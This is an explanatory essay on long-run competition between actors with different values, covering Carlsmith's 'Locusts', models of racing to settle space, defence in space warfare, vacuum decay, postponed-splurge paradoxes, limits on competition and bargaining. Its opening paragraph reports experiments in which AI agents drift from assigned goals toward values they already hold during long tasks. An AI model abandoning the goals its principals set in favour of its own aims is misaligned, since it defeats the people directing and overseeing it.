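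Recent experiments, including *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), have found that many AI agents drift from their assigned goals during long tasks, especially when those goals conflict with values they already hold strongly. This is only indirect evidence about the hypothesis, because the agents were carrying out tasks, not being trained. But it suggests that an actor with deeply held aims might fail in the opposite way from Carlsmith's altruist. Competing at full strength would be only its temporary goal, and it might abandon that goal and start devoting resources to its deeper aims before its position was secure.

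## Rivals who want growth itself, and other cases where copying fails

An actor whose aims survive the wait can still do badly if it must give up more than its rival does to act the same way. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether caring about joy, beauty or the weak puts people at a disadvantage that good planning cannot remove. He thinks it may, and that rivals with Locust-like values are the hardest case.

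### Labour and the values that direct it

Once machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, human workers will not be able to compete. Carlsmith doubts that a lasting taste for human priests or poets will change this much. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. Parents don't need to be good at fighting to protect their sleeping children, because they can hire a guard. The guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value.

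People could similarly have AI systems earn money and fight wars for them, then spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. Their values would then be competitive even though their own labour was not. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and is unsure that minds divide so neatly into goals and skills, but he accepts it for the sake of argument to see whether any problem remains.

Carlsmith thinks some values would remain a competitive disadvantage even without an "alignment tax", the extra cost of building AI that pursues the aims its makers intended. Suppose researchers eliminated this cost, so that a machine could serve any aim equally well. A machine whose owner forbids it to lie could still lose to an equally capable machine whose owner doesn't care whether it lies. Better alignment techniques would not remove this disadvantage, because it comes from the content of the owner's values.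 Carlsmith considers this the clearest way to explain why people still worry about a world that has solved alignment. He mentions *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper about how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine rebelling.

The argument also requires people to keep owning the machines. In the Forethought interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith points out that markets respond to preferences in proportion to wealth. People who could no longer earn anything and had no capital would have no resources to compete with, however patient they were.

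### A rival that enjoys the waste

Most competitors want resources for some further purpose. A rival that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would regret burning a galaxy for a little extra speed as much as an actor that wants happy lives would, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of negative-sum competition, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

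Locusts want to consume resources quickly and have no further purpose. In Carlsmith's example, competitors arrive at a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The Locusts do so gladly. An actor that wants to save the galaxy for happy lives must burn it too or fall behind. Copying the Locusts at every step would win that actor an equal share of the territory, but would leave very little of it to use.

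The same problem arises with weapons. A rival that likes building them for their own sake has no reason to agree to a limit, and every missile its opponent builds in response leaves only the opponent worse off.

Carlsmith says that how much this matters depends on the physics of settling space, and he claims no expertise in that. Shulman had already accepted that his Eudaimonians would have to burn resources early in the race, but he expected most of the universe to survive. Whether he was right depends on how long they would have to keep burning resources to stay competitive.

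### When to burn and when to stop

As the universe fills up, extra speed wins less territory, so an actor that wants to use galaxies eventually does better to stop burning them. A simple model gives a rough idea of when. Suppose the actor and the Locusts start from almost the same place and spread at the same speed, so that each holds half of an expanding sphere. At first, both burn every galaxy they reach. At distance *x* from home the actor stops burning, and from then on its probes are slower than the Locusts' by a fraction *e*.

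Locusts at the edge of their own half can now fly diagonally into the actor's half and sometimes arrive first. To reach a galaxy at distance *r* from home and at an angle φ inside the actor's half, they have to travel √(r² + x² − 2rx cos φ), while the actor travels only r − x. The Locusts win if their journey is shorter than (r − x)/(1 − e). For small values of *e*, this means they take everything within an angle of about:

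φ ≈ (r − x) × √(2e / (rx))

At distance *r*, the actor loses a fraction sin φ of its half. Adding up these losses out to the furthest reachable galaxies gives the total the actor loses by stopping at *x*. The best stopping point minimizes the sum of this loss and the galaxies already burned.

| Speed gained by burning | Best point to stop (share of full distance) | Burned by the actor | Lost to the Locusts | Kept by the actor |
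|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18% | 0.6% | 2% | 97% |
| 1% | 36% | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 10% | 52% | 14% | 18% | 68% |

The last three columns are percentages of the actor's half. The actor can burn everything for more than a third of the distance and destroy only 5% of its territory, because most of a sphere's volume lies far from the centre. If it never burned anything, a 1% disadvantage from the start would leave it with almost nothing, like the slower civilisation confined to a small part of one galaxy. If it never stopped burning, it would have only the last galaxies it reached.

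The model assumes that space has a limit and that the actor knows roughly where it is. In an endless race, the actor would never reach a point to stop. The model also assumes that burning a galaxy always gives the same gain in speed, which cannot be true near the speed of light. Probes already travelling at 99% of that speed can gain at most about 1%, however much they burn. Carlsmith says some people he knows are optimistic partly because they expect everyone to reach a maximum speed.

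An agreement may also be possible with some Locusts. In the 1% case, they gain a tenth of the actor's half by racing. The actor could offer them 12% of that half not to race, and would keep 88% instead of 85%. Locusts that wanted to consume as much as possible in total should accept, if each side could trust the other. Locusts that cared only about consuming quickly would refuse, and Carlsmith has this kind in mind. In the Forethought interview, he adds that even when the parties coordinate, those who want to use the resources for something else are in the worst bargaining position. In this example, the actor would be paying the Locusts not to do damage that a rival with ordinary aims would also want to avoid.

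### Other disadvantages that come from values

Carlsmith lists several more ways in which copying could fail, and deferral helps with some of them more than others.

Moral limits on means are the simplest case. Deferral does not help an actor that refuses to lie, cheat or steal, because it cannot postpone the refusal. It can try to compensate with other strengths, such as a reputation for honesty that may win it allies. Carlsmith observes that the side with scruples usually wins anyway in fiction, but he doesn't rely on that.

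An actor may also hate the effects of the most effective strategy, even if it has no rule against using it. The most productive political system might exploit its workers or need a dictator. Carlsmith takes little comfort from the success of liberal economies, because a century or so of evidence covers very few of the systems people could try. Deferral can help here if later good makes up for earlier harm. Suppose a cruel regime causes 1,000 units of suffering during the competition but raises the chance of winning a million units of happiness by ten percentage points. An actor that adds up happiness and suffering will accept, since the expected gain of 100,000 units of happiness exceeds the suffering, but someone who thinks that happiness for one group cannot justify misery for another will refuse.

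An actor with fragile dependants can save first to reduce the share of its wealth needed to protect them, but only if its wealth grows faster than the cost of protection. Suppose protecting a human population takes 10% of an actor's wealth today and the cost stays the same in absolute terms. If the actor's wealth grows by 5% a year, protection will take less than 0.1% of it after a century. But attackers grow richer too, which can raise the cost of protection. If that cost rises as fast as the actor's wealth, its share never falls, and waiting only prolongs the danger to the population.

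A competitor may not mind what its successors want, perhaps because it regards them as its children and wishes them well whatever they choose. It can then save what others spend on preventing value drift. Deferral puts those others at a greater disadvantage, because an actor that plans to spend on its aims in a thousand years needs those aims to last that long. If keeping them intact costs 0.2% of its wealth each year, its wealth relative to that competitor's will halve about every 350 years. The actor could survive this in a contest that lasted a century or two.

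Some values also attract supporters more easily than others, as Christiano noted. An actor that defers its aims has more money to spend on persuasion but less to show potential recruits, because it has not yet built anything it believes in and has to rely on promises. A rival with Locust-like values can point to its growth as evidence that it is already achieving its aims.

Carlsmith's last example is an agent that gains an advantage by thinking less. It may adopt a strategy that causes suffering without asking itself whether it minds, though it would be horrified if it did. A more reflective rival can use deferral to offset some of this advantage fairly well, by gathering resources now and deciding later how to use them. But it cannot postpone thinking about whether the strategy itself is wrong. A commenter on the talk suggests that a race to launch space probes could particularly disadvantage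 people who want to reflect first. If nobody can recall the probes, mistakes in their instructions may be permanent, so some of the thinking has to happen before launch.

### How much depends on the choice of rival

A member of the audience asked why these failures should favour bad values, since a rival might also have scruples or vulnerable dependants. Carlsmith conceded that his method was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible values for the ones that beat his own. Locusts are an extreme case because he defined them as wanting the outcome that everyone else would agree to avoid.

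Another questioner thought the strategy-stealing assumption was obviously false, because someone whose only wish is to solve a nearly impossible mathematical puzzle will need very different strategies from everyone else. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption cannot hold for every possible value. He suggested starting with one's own values and looking for particular disadvantages they have in competition with other values.

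The threat therefore depends on which rivals are likely to appear. Carlsmith is somewhat hopeful, because the process that generates competitors may never produce the dangerous ones. When a questioner asked about aliens with Locust-like values, Carlsmith said he would not be surprised if life were so rare that nobody else was within reach. This is less reassuring about moral limits, because many successful strategies seem to require ruthlessness, and a rival doesn't need unusual values to benefit from having fewer scruples.

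Locusts could also develop gradually. A questioner pointed out that the first ones would probably be only partly Locust-like, and Carlsmith replied that competition would still push in that direction. An organisation that wants growth mainly for the sake of a hospital may lose ground to one that wants it a little more for its own sake. Stopping such rivals from arising or becoming powerful would require limits on competition that Carlsmith finds frightening.

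He also came to regret the word "locust". In the Forethought interview, he says that it makes these agents sound like pests and encourages people to think of them as enemies of civilisation. He wants bargains to include them wherever possible. Some of the agents the term covers merely tolerate conflict or waste better than others do, and these should be easier to deal with than the pure case.

One commenter on the talk thought people were using "values" to mean both the strategies by which an animal or a traditional culture survives and the goals of a utilitarian or a paperclip maximiser, which may have nothing to do with survival. This distinction helps explain why people disagree about copying. An actor can postpone a goal and still have it later, but a culture that stops practising its customs to compete may no longer be the same culture.

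### Whether the first to arrive can keep a galaxy

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition from Locusts. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk objected that this depends on who would win a war in space. The commenter put the probability of defence dominance, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to seize, at about 80%. On that estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

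The commenter's reason was that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of their resources on defence, and an attacker would have to use far more to dislodge them. Others in the discussion found this too brief to support a figure of 80%. Carlsmith had remarked in the talk that people often tell him, with surprising confidence, that space favours the defender.

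Four months later, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a longer argument in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side controls all the energy of its own galaxy and has invented everything useful that known physics allows.

The attacker could use lasers powered by collectors around billions of stars. The beams would hit without warning, because no signal travels faster than light. But the attacker would only know where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course at random.

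Millidge says he is not a physicist, and some of his figures look wrong. He says that 10³² joules would blow the Earth apart and that a beam of 10³⁵ watts would deliver this energy in ten microseconds, but it would take about a thousandth of a second. He also mentions an array thousands of kilometres wide, but focusing visible light on a target a few hundred kilometres across at that distance would require one tens of millions of kilometres wide. Neither error undermines his conclusion, though needing the larger array makes the attacker's task harder than he suggests.

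The attacker could instead launch solid projectiles at close to the speed of light, with sensors and the ability to steer towards moving targets. But a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and one at 99% would arrive about 25,000 years after it. A defender that spotted the projectile would only have to push it off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, when a projectile at 90% of light speed is one light-year away, would move it about 35,000 kilometres by the time it arrives. The projectile could correct its course, but it carries limited fuel, while the defender's lasers can draw power from a star.

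An invasion fleet would do worst, because it would have to slow down. While it did, its engines would point towards the defender, who could see it coming for thousands of years. The fleet would then have to fight an established civilisation while relying on supply lines millions of light-years long.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that an attacker would usually lose more from a war than it could gain. He allows that an attacker might hate the defender enough to accept the losses, or might strike a young civilisation that had not yet dispersed. Locusts that enjoyed war for its own sake would also accept the losses, but locusts that wanted only to grow would do better to leave a defended galaxy alone. In a video on the same argument, Wiblin says that even a paperclip maximiser would end up with more paperclips by staying at home.

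Much of this advantage comes from distance, so it is weaker between rivals that share a galaxy. Wiblin thinks an attacker's best hope would be to slip in self-copying machines that could build up forces inside the defender's territory. An actor that had divided a galaxy with Locusts would have them nearby from the start.

The commenter's 20% counts the chance that defenders cannot hold what they have, but not the galaxies that Locusts reach first or those that both sides burn on the way. In the model of the burning race, an actor facing a 1% disadvantage loses 15% of its half even though neither side attacks the other. Wiblin argues that if defence is easy, the race to settle will decide almost everything, because whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it. Defence dominance therefore gives an actor a safe point at which to stop competing, but it also means that an actor loses more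 by arriving late.

### Soft targets and vacuum decay

The commenter who favoured defence dominance said it could be upset because the structures that make the best use of a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack. Millidge likewise thinks that a cautious civilisation would pull the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats, accepting some loss of efficiency. That loss would fall mainly on an actor with something to protect. Locusts that have already burned a galaxy have nothing left there to defend, but an actor that waited in order to fill the galaxy with happy lives would support fewer of them.

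The other possibility is a weapon that destroys territory without capturing it. If Locusts could set off exploding stars or collapse matter into black holes, and gained from doing so, they could consume large parts of the universe however well it was defended. The most extreme case is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a small region that dropped into a lower one would convert everything around it. *Vacuum Decay*, a report on a survey of experts, explains that this could happen spontaneously, though extremely rarely, or if enough energy were concentrated in a small volume. *Destroying the universe* describes the result as a bubble whose wall expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. At that speed, there would be almost no warning and no way to outrun it.

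The commenter put the chance that someone in our universe could trigger vacuum decay at perhaps 40%, deferring to better-informed people. Another reader thought this contradicted their confidence in defence. The commenter replied that they had meant defence against the capture of resources, and vacuum decay captures nothing. The two views are consistent, but an actor waiting to pursue its values needs its galaxies to survive as well as stay under its control. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that defence is dominant and nobody can trigger decay is only 48%. The chance of survival could be higher, since people may never use such a weapon even if they can build it.

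Most competitors would have little reason to start the decay, since locusts that wanted to keep growing would lose everything they might have consumed. Another participant in the discussion imagined an exception, in which a group that wants to use its resources quickly starts the decay inside its own region. The part not yet destroyed would then be worth less to rivals with slower plans, who might stop fighting for it. The commenter who favoured defence dominance agreed that this was possible in principle. An actor that defers its aims for billions of years would be especially vulnerable to this tactic, because its plans are the slowest of all, and would gain nothing by copying it.

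Another commenter doubted that distance offers much protection. If civilisations can predict one another's decisions, they might be able to make threats without ever meeting, and agents that wanted this kind of influence could be more dangerous than ordinary Locusts. The commenter who had defended the 80% figure said it did not cover such conflicts. Nobody in the exchange explained how to estimate the danger.

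### What a Locust world would be like

How much an actor should sacrifice to keep territory from Locusts depends on what the Locusts would do with it. Carlsmith thinks the dead universe full of identical machines that many writers imagine may be too bleak, since successful Locusts would have to be very good at a lot of things. Real locusts and cancers grow fast, but they plan badly and can't build things like spaceships. Agents that won a long competition against intelligent rivals would probably need advanced science and complicated technology, and would keep learning. One questioner suggested that a superintelligence might find it more efficient to release a simple, mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith agreed this could happen, but expected such a blight to lose to cleverer opponents if there was enough competition.

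Intelligent Locusts would not have lives worth living unless they were also conscious. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states is conscious. If so, a Locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Bostrom's modules illustrate the opposite possibility, that a group of specialised programs could do everything a conscious mind does without being conscious. Even if the Locusts were conscious, their experiences might be mostly unpleasant. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but Carlsmith is less confident of this link than of the one between self-modelling and consciousness.

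Cooperation has a better chance of surviving because agents that can keep agreements avoid wasteful fights and can build things that none of them could build alone. But this gives them a reason to be considerate only towards those who can help or harm them. Carlsmith doubts that this consideration would extend to the weak, which is where people most want kindness.

The argument for beauty is even weaker. It rests on the hope that whatever works well will also look beautiful, as a running gazelle does, but Carlsmith replies that missiles are not especially beautiful and factories are only "okay". A Locust world might at least be less dreary than a universe tiled with paperclips, because it might have many kinds of agents constantly adapting to one another, though he adds that there would still be war.

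All these hopes face the same difficulty, which is that qualities that go together under weak selection may not do so under intense selection. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but the best player in the world is unlikely to be the tallest person. If competition selects only for power, a quality that usually accompanies power will still disappear wherever an agent can do slightly better without it. A quality survives reliably only if every effective agent needs it, and nobody has shown this for consciousness or joy.

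Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the hope that very intelligent agents would discover what is right and do it. In the Forethought interview, he compares morality to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which mistakes make people more powerful. Intelligent minds would normally get the mathematics right, but strong enough selection would favour minds with a blind spot for that branch, or minds that knew the truth and ignored it. He thinks agents could know what was good and still lose the motivation to pursue it, if that motivation put them at a disadvantage.

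Competition between species produced human beings, and competition between firms has made many people richer, which gives some reason for optimism. Carlsmith responds with a story in which a small fish creates a middle-sized one, which later creates a big fish that eats it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process went as far as it did and still have good reason to stop it there. He adds that market competition takes place under rules that restrict violence, and that it serves people only while they have money to spend.

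One commenter, more sympathetic to Locusts than most, was not convinced that all value would disappear unless people preserved human values for ever, and thought the right amount of competition was probably much higher than most people would find comfortable. Carlsmith says that a Locust future might be acceptable, perhaps as mixed as nature is today. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly end very badly, so he would not want to risk it.

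An actor should also race the Locusts less hard if it sees some value in the territory they take. In the model with a 1% speed gain, an actor that saw no value in Locust territory should burn everything for the first 36% of the distance. If it valued a Locust galaxy half as much as one of its own, it should stop at about 30%.

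## When waiting can end, and what futures follow

An actor that plans to stop competing once it is secure can also fail by never stopping. If waiting another year always gains it more than acting now, it has a reason to wait every year.

### Gains that never run out

The economist Tjalling Koopmans ran into this problem in the 1960s, when he asked how much a society should save if it counts everyone's enjoyment equally, whenever they live. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that a society that has built up capital can later run it down in a splurge of consumption, and that a later splurge reaches more people if the population keeps growing. With growth of 2% a year, a 35-year delay doubles their number, provided the society invests enough in the meantime to keep capital per head from falling. Another 35 years doubles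 it again, so there is no best date and the society ends up saving everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

The philosopher John Pollock gave a simpler version in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). EverBetter Wine improves forever, so whenever its owner drinks it, a later date would have been better. But never drinking it is worst of all.

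In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a crueller case. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The next evening, and every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. The man thinks each deal is good, accepts them all, and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake was to judge each offer without asking which later offers he would accept.

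A fixed end date solves the problem. In Koopmans's model, a society that knows when its world will end uses up its capital by that date, but the further away the date is, the less people consume at the start. According to a summary of Koopmans's work in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, some discount rates give a planner a clear answer over a fixed period but leave nothing to maximise over an endless one.

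Diminishing gains also make it easier to stop waiting. Suppose the wine scores 50 out of 100 after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. There is still no best date, but an owner who opens it after ninety-nine years would gain less than one point by waiting any longer. Arntzenius and his colleagues think "pick a large number" is useful advice when there is a ceiling like this. Without a ceiling, they can say only that later dates are better than earlier ones.

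A risk of losing the wine can create a best date to drink it, even if its quality has no upper limit. If the wine improves by one point every year and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the bottle, the owner should drink it after about a century.

The remaining answer is to bind oneself to a plan. In one thought experiment, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve that she may eat as many as she likes, but must leave Eden if she takes infinitely many. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she will do well, although two million would have been slightly better. Only resolving to stop would not help, because after the millionth piece she would have a good reason to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that perfectly rational people can suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

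In his will, Franklin bound his trustees in this way by naming the year in which they had to pay out. Shiell's solution to Koopmans's paradox also binds later generations. Early generations save until the economy reaches the highest level of consumption it can sustain forever. Later ones promise never to consume more than that, so no generation saves for a future splurge.

A fixed date for ending the wait is risky in a rivalry because the actor may not be secure when it arrives. It would do better to bind itself to start using resources for its values when some condition holds. Three conditions might be suitable: nothing is left to claim, defence no longer takes many resources, or an agreement or authority limits the rivalry.

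### When there is nothing left to claim

If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, the race to claim space will be nearly over in about 100 billion years. After that, an actor can spend resources on its aims without losing new territory, though it might have another reason to keep waiting.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we see no aliens because most of them are inactive until the universe gets colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It rests on a limit from physics. To erase one bit of information, a computer must use at least this much energy:

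E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of bits that a given amount of energy can erase. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in the long run its temperature will halve roughly every 12 billion years. It will stop falling after about 1.2 trillion years, when the universe reaches a minimum temperature set by its expansion. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

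Almost all of this gain comes after the race for territory is over. Waiting 100 billion years would multiply the possible computation by only about 300. Because the gain is so slow, the break-even rule implies that an actor that wants as much computation as possible should keep waiting only if its yearly risk of losing its resources or its aims is below about one in 17 billion. The technology for locking in aims might keep the risk that low if it works as well as its proponents hope.

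Charles Bennett, a physicist who helped to develop the theory of how much energy computing requires, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that aliens have no need to wait. A computer that erases information has to put the resulting disorder somewhere, and the 2017 argument assumes that it must go into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be. Each bit of order left in them can absorb one erased bit at any temperature, so waiting for the universe to cool would not let aliens erase more information this way.

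This seems to settle what is possible in principle, though a civilisation whose machines could only release their heat into space would still benefit from the cold. The reply is good news for an actor that has postponed its aims, because it can start using its resources when the frontier closes and would not have to guard them for another trillion years. Waiting may even be wasteful, because stars keep radiating energy into empty space unless somebody stops them.

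The actor might still meet a rival that never stopped competing. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk worried that a civilisation that had limited competition at home to protect what it valued would lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or get caught in an arms race, though he doubts any aliens are within reach. The philosopher William MacAskill is less sure. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about a 50% chance that aliens eventually settled our part of the universe.

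Neither guess has much evidence, but a small reserve could be enough insurance. Keeping 1% of one's resources for defence is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the rest by a little over one percentage point. This works best if both civilisations have already discovered all useful technology. Otherwise, the one that kept competing may be too far ahead technologically for any reserve to protect the other.

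### When defence is cheap

Whether defenders would have the advantage in space is still in dispute. Even a large advantage may not protect an actor whose rival is growing faster. Suppose two actors are equally rich and an attacker must spend 100 times as much as a defender to win. One actor puts 10% of its wealth into defence and starts spending on its aims. Its rival would need ten times the actor's wealth to conquer it. If the rival's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, it will have that much in 230 years.

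This could not happen once the frontier had closed. An actor that held half of all resources could never face a rival with more than the other half, so even a modest advantage in defence would keep it safe. It is therefore much better to stop waiting when the frontier has closed and defence takes fewer resources than attack than when only one of these is true.

When territory is easy to defend, everyone who holds it is protected, including people who use it badly. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if a distant settlement began to create vast suffering, nobody could fight a just war to stop it. An actor that cares only about its own galaxies can ignore this, but one that cares about suffering everywhere has to influence what others will do before they become impossible to dislodge, so it cannot postpone that part of its aims until it is secure.

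### Limiting the competition

If an actor cannot match a rival by copying it, Carlsmith's answer is to prevent such rivals from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. An authority could forbid creating agents with Locust-like values, or it could restrict what all agents do by limiting space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology or the build-up of arms.

The ban is hard to apply because an actor that has postponed its aims behaves exactly like a Locust during the race. Inspectors could tell them apart only by reading their minds. Limits on behaviour avoid this problem and remove much of the need to wait. If a treaty capped the growth of everyone's wealth below what their investments earned, each party could spend the difference on its aims without falling behind. But Locusts would sign such a treaty only under pressure or in return for something else.

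MacAskill proposes a limit of this kind in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources beyond the Earth. Those resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the Earth gets from the sun, so the first country or company to take them could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone.

Someone would have to enforce such a rule. Bostrom's singleton could do it, but MacAskill thinks two countries might also do it together. They would build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to check. This would solve the commitment problem, but only if people learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

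Carlsmith is not sure that anyone could limit competition for long. An authority that tried would have to foresee new kinds of rivalry, including rivalry among its own officials and machines. Selection also happens at many levels at once, and it is unclear whether the authority would have to suppress all of it. It would also have to keep its own values from drifting, preferably without ending all learning and exploration.

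He finds these measures frightening even if they are possible. They remind him of Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to prevent dangerous rivals could easily become a tyranny, and a more stable one than any in the past. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design the population would not need to spy on it, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime.

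Stagnation is a less obvious danger. Guilds and monopolies use their power to keep out competitors who might do better, and then they get worse. A world with a single protected culture might have nobody left to show what that culture was doing wrong.

People who favour more control also tend to picture the version they would design, which may not be the version they get. Suppose that unrestricted competition would achieve 30% of the value the future could have, a well-designed set of limits 80%, and a bad one 5%. Limits are then worth having only if the chance of getting the good version is above one in three. These figures are invented, and someone who expected a Locust future to be worthless would accept limits at much worse odds. One questioner said that Carlsmith's position sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they limit markets, and Carlsmith agreed that he was not departing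 far from it.

### What the possible endings would be worth

Suppose when the race for space begins, Shulman's Eudaimonians hold 60% of the resources, a group that wants to build shrines holds 30%, and Locusts hold 10%. The share of resources that eventually supports happy lives depends on how the waiting ends.

| How it ends | Share that supports happy lives |
|---|---|
| All groups compete equally well, become secure and act on their aims | About 60% |
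| The rivalry never ends | None |
| The Eudaimonians keep their share but forget what it was for | None, except by accident |
| The Locusts have a lasting advantage in speed | Almost none |
| The Eudaimonians and the shrine-builders make a deal | Between 60% and 90% |

In the first case, waiting preserves the initial division, so the important question is how the groups got their shares. Patient actors can increase theirs, but slowly. If a fund grows one percentage point a year faster than its rivals, it will be only 35% ahead of them after thirty years, and space might be divided up within that time. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops. He thinks people alive today may see several events whose effects last as long as civilisation does, including the settlement of space, the first immortal people, and institutions that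 AI systems enforce, though he is not confident that such events will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that even if early shares last for ever, this does not give individuals a reason to gather power first and think about its use later. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power, and people's values would never converge, however long they reflected. On the essay's figures, a lifetime of seeking power might multiply that person's power by a hundred, which would add about a millionth of the value the future could have. Suppose instead that many people would come to agree on what is good, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving,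 in which case it would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would also add a millionth, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person can do more than that. The argument is weaker for a government or company that already has a large share of the world's power, since doubling that share would change far more.

If the rivalry may never end, a small result now could be better than a large one later. Suppose an actor could achieve one unit of what it wants today, or a hundred units after the contest. Waiting is better only if the chance of reaching the end is above 1%. Most actors could accept those odds, but an actor in a permanent contest will never reach the end, and it would do better to put what it can toward its aims while it survives.

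Winners who become rich and secure will not necessarily turn to their higher aims, even though a person can use only so much comfort and there is always more good to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, could earn $800 billion a year from it without touching their capital. The billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Many may intend to give more later, but the figure is weak evidence that great wealth does not by itself make people generous.

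Winners who had forgotten their aims, or never had any, might still do some good by accident. Even Locusts would need knowledge and engineering, which some people value for their own sake. But someone who loves collecting books will own far more of them than someone who only wants to be well read. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think a future in which nobody aims at the good is unlikely to come close to the best one.

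Another essay in the same series models the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. If there are ten factors and people get each one 80% right, the future has only 11% of its possible value. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The objection matters here because winners who had stopped caring about happiness might create huge numbers of suffering workers if that were convenient.

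### Bargaining instead of waiting

Moorhouse and MacAskill are most hopeful about trade between groups that want different things. If most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could sometimes share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that have both.

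The shrine-builders in the example might be just as easy to satisfy if they wanted shrines only near the Earth, and the Eudaimonians could then have almost all of the combined 90%. But if the shrine-builders wanted as many shrines as possible, anywhere, there would be little to trade, and each group would do about as well by keeping its own share. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that groups with similar values may gain least from trade. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

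This complicates deferral, because the actors best suited to waiting are those who always want more and do not care how soon they get it. They can outlast almost everyone else, but they may have little to gain from bargaining with one another at the end.

Actors that postpone their aims might do better to bargain early. Someone who wants a comfortable life might today exchange a claim to a distant galaxy for a house. Once rich enough to have every comfort, that person may care only about galaxies and refuse to sell. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the same bargaining procedure can therefore give very different results at different times. An actor that has postponed its aims can still buy such claims now, since this is investing rather than spending on its aims, but nobody can yet enforce a contract about a distant galaxy.

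A majority could also forbid things that a minority values highly, or a few people could gain so much power that no one would bargain for most views. Even so, the prospect of trade is one reason MacAskill has become more optimistic. He used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value, and he now estimates 5% to 10%.

His main worry about bargaining is threats. Rivals can extort resources from an actor that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. If that actor is also unwilling to make such threats, it could lose most of what it saved. The outcome is worse if rivals carry out their threats. Suppose an actor thinks a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. If executed threats used 1% of all galaxies and happy lives filled the other 99%, that actor would consider the whole future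 slightly worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this.
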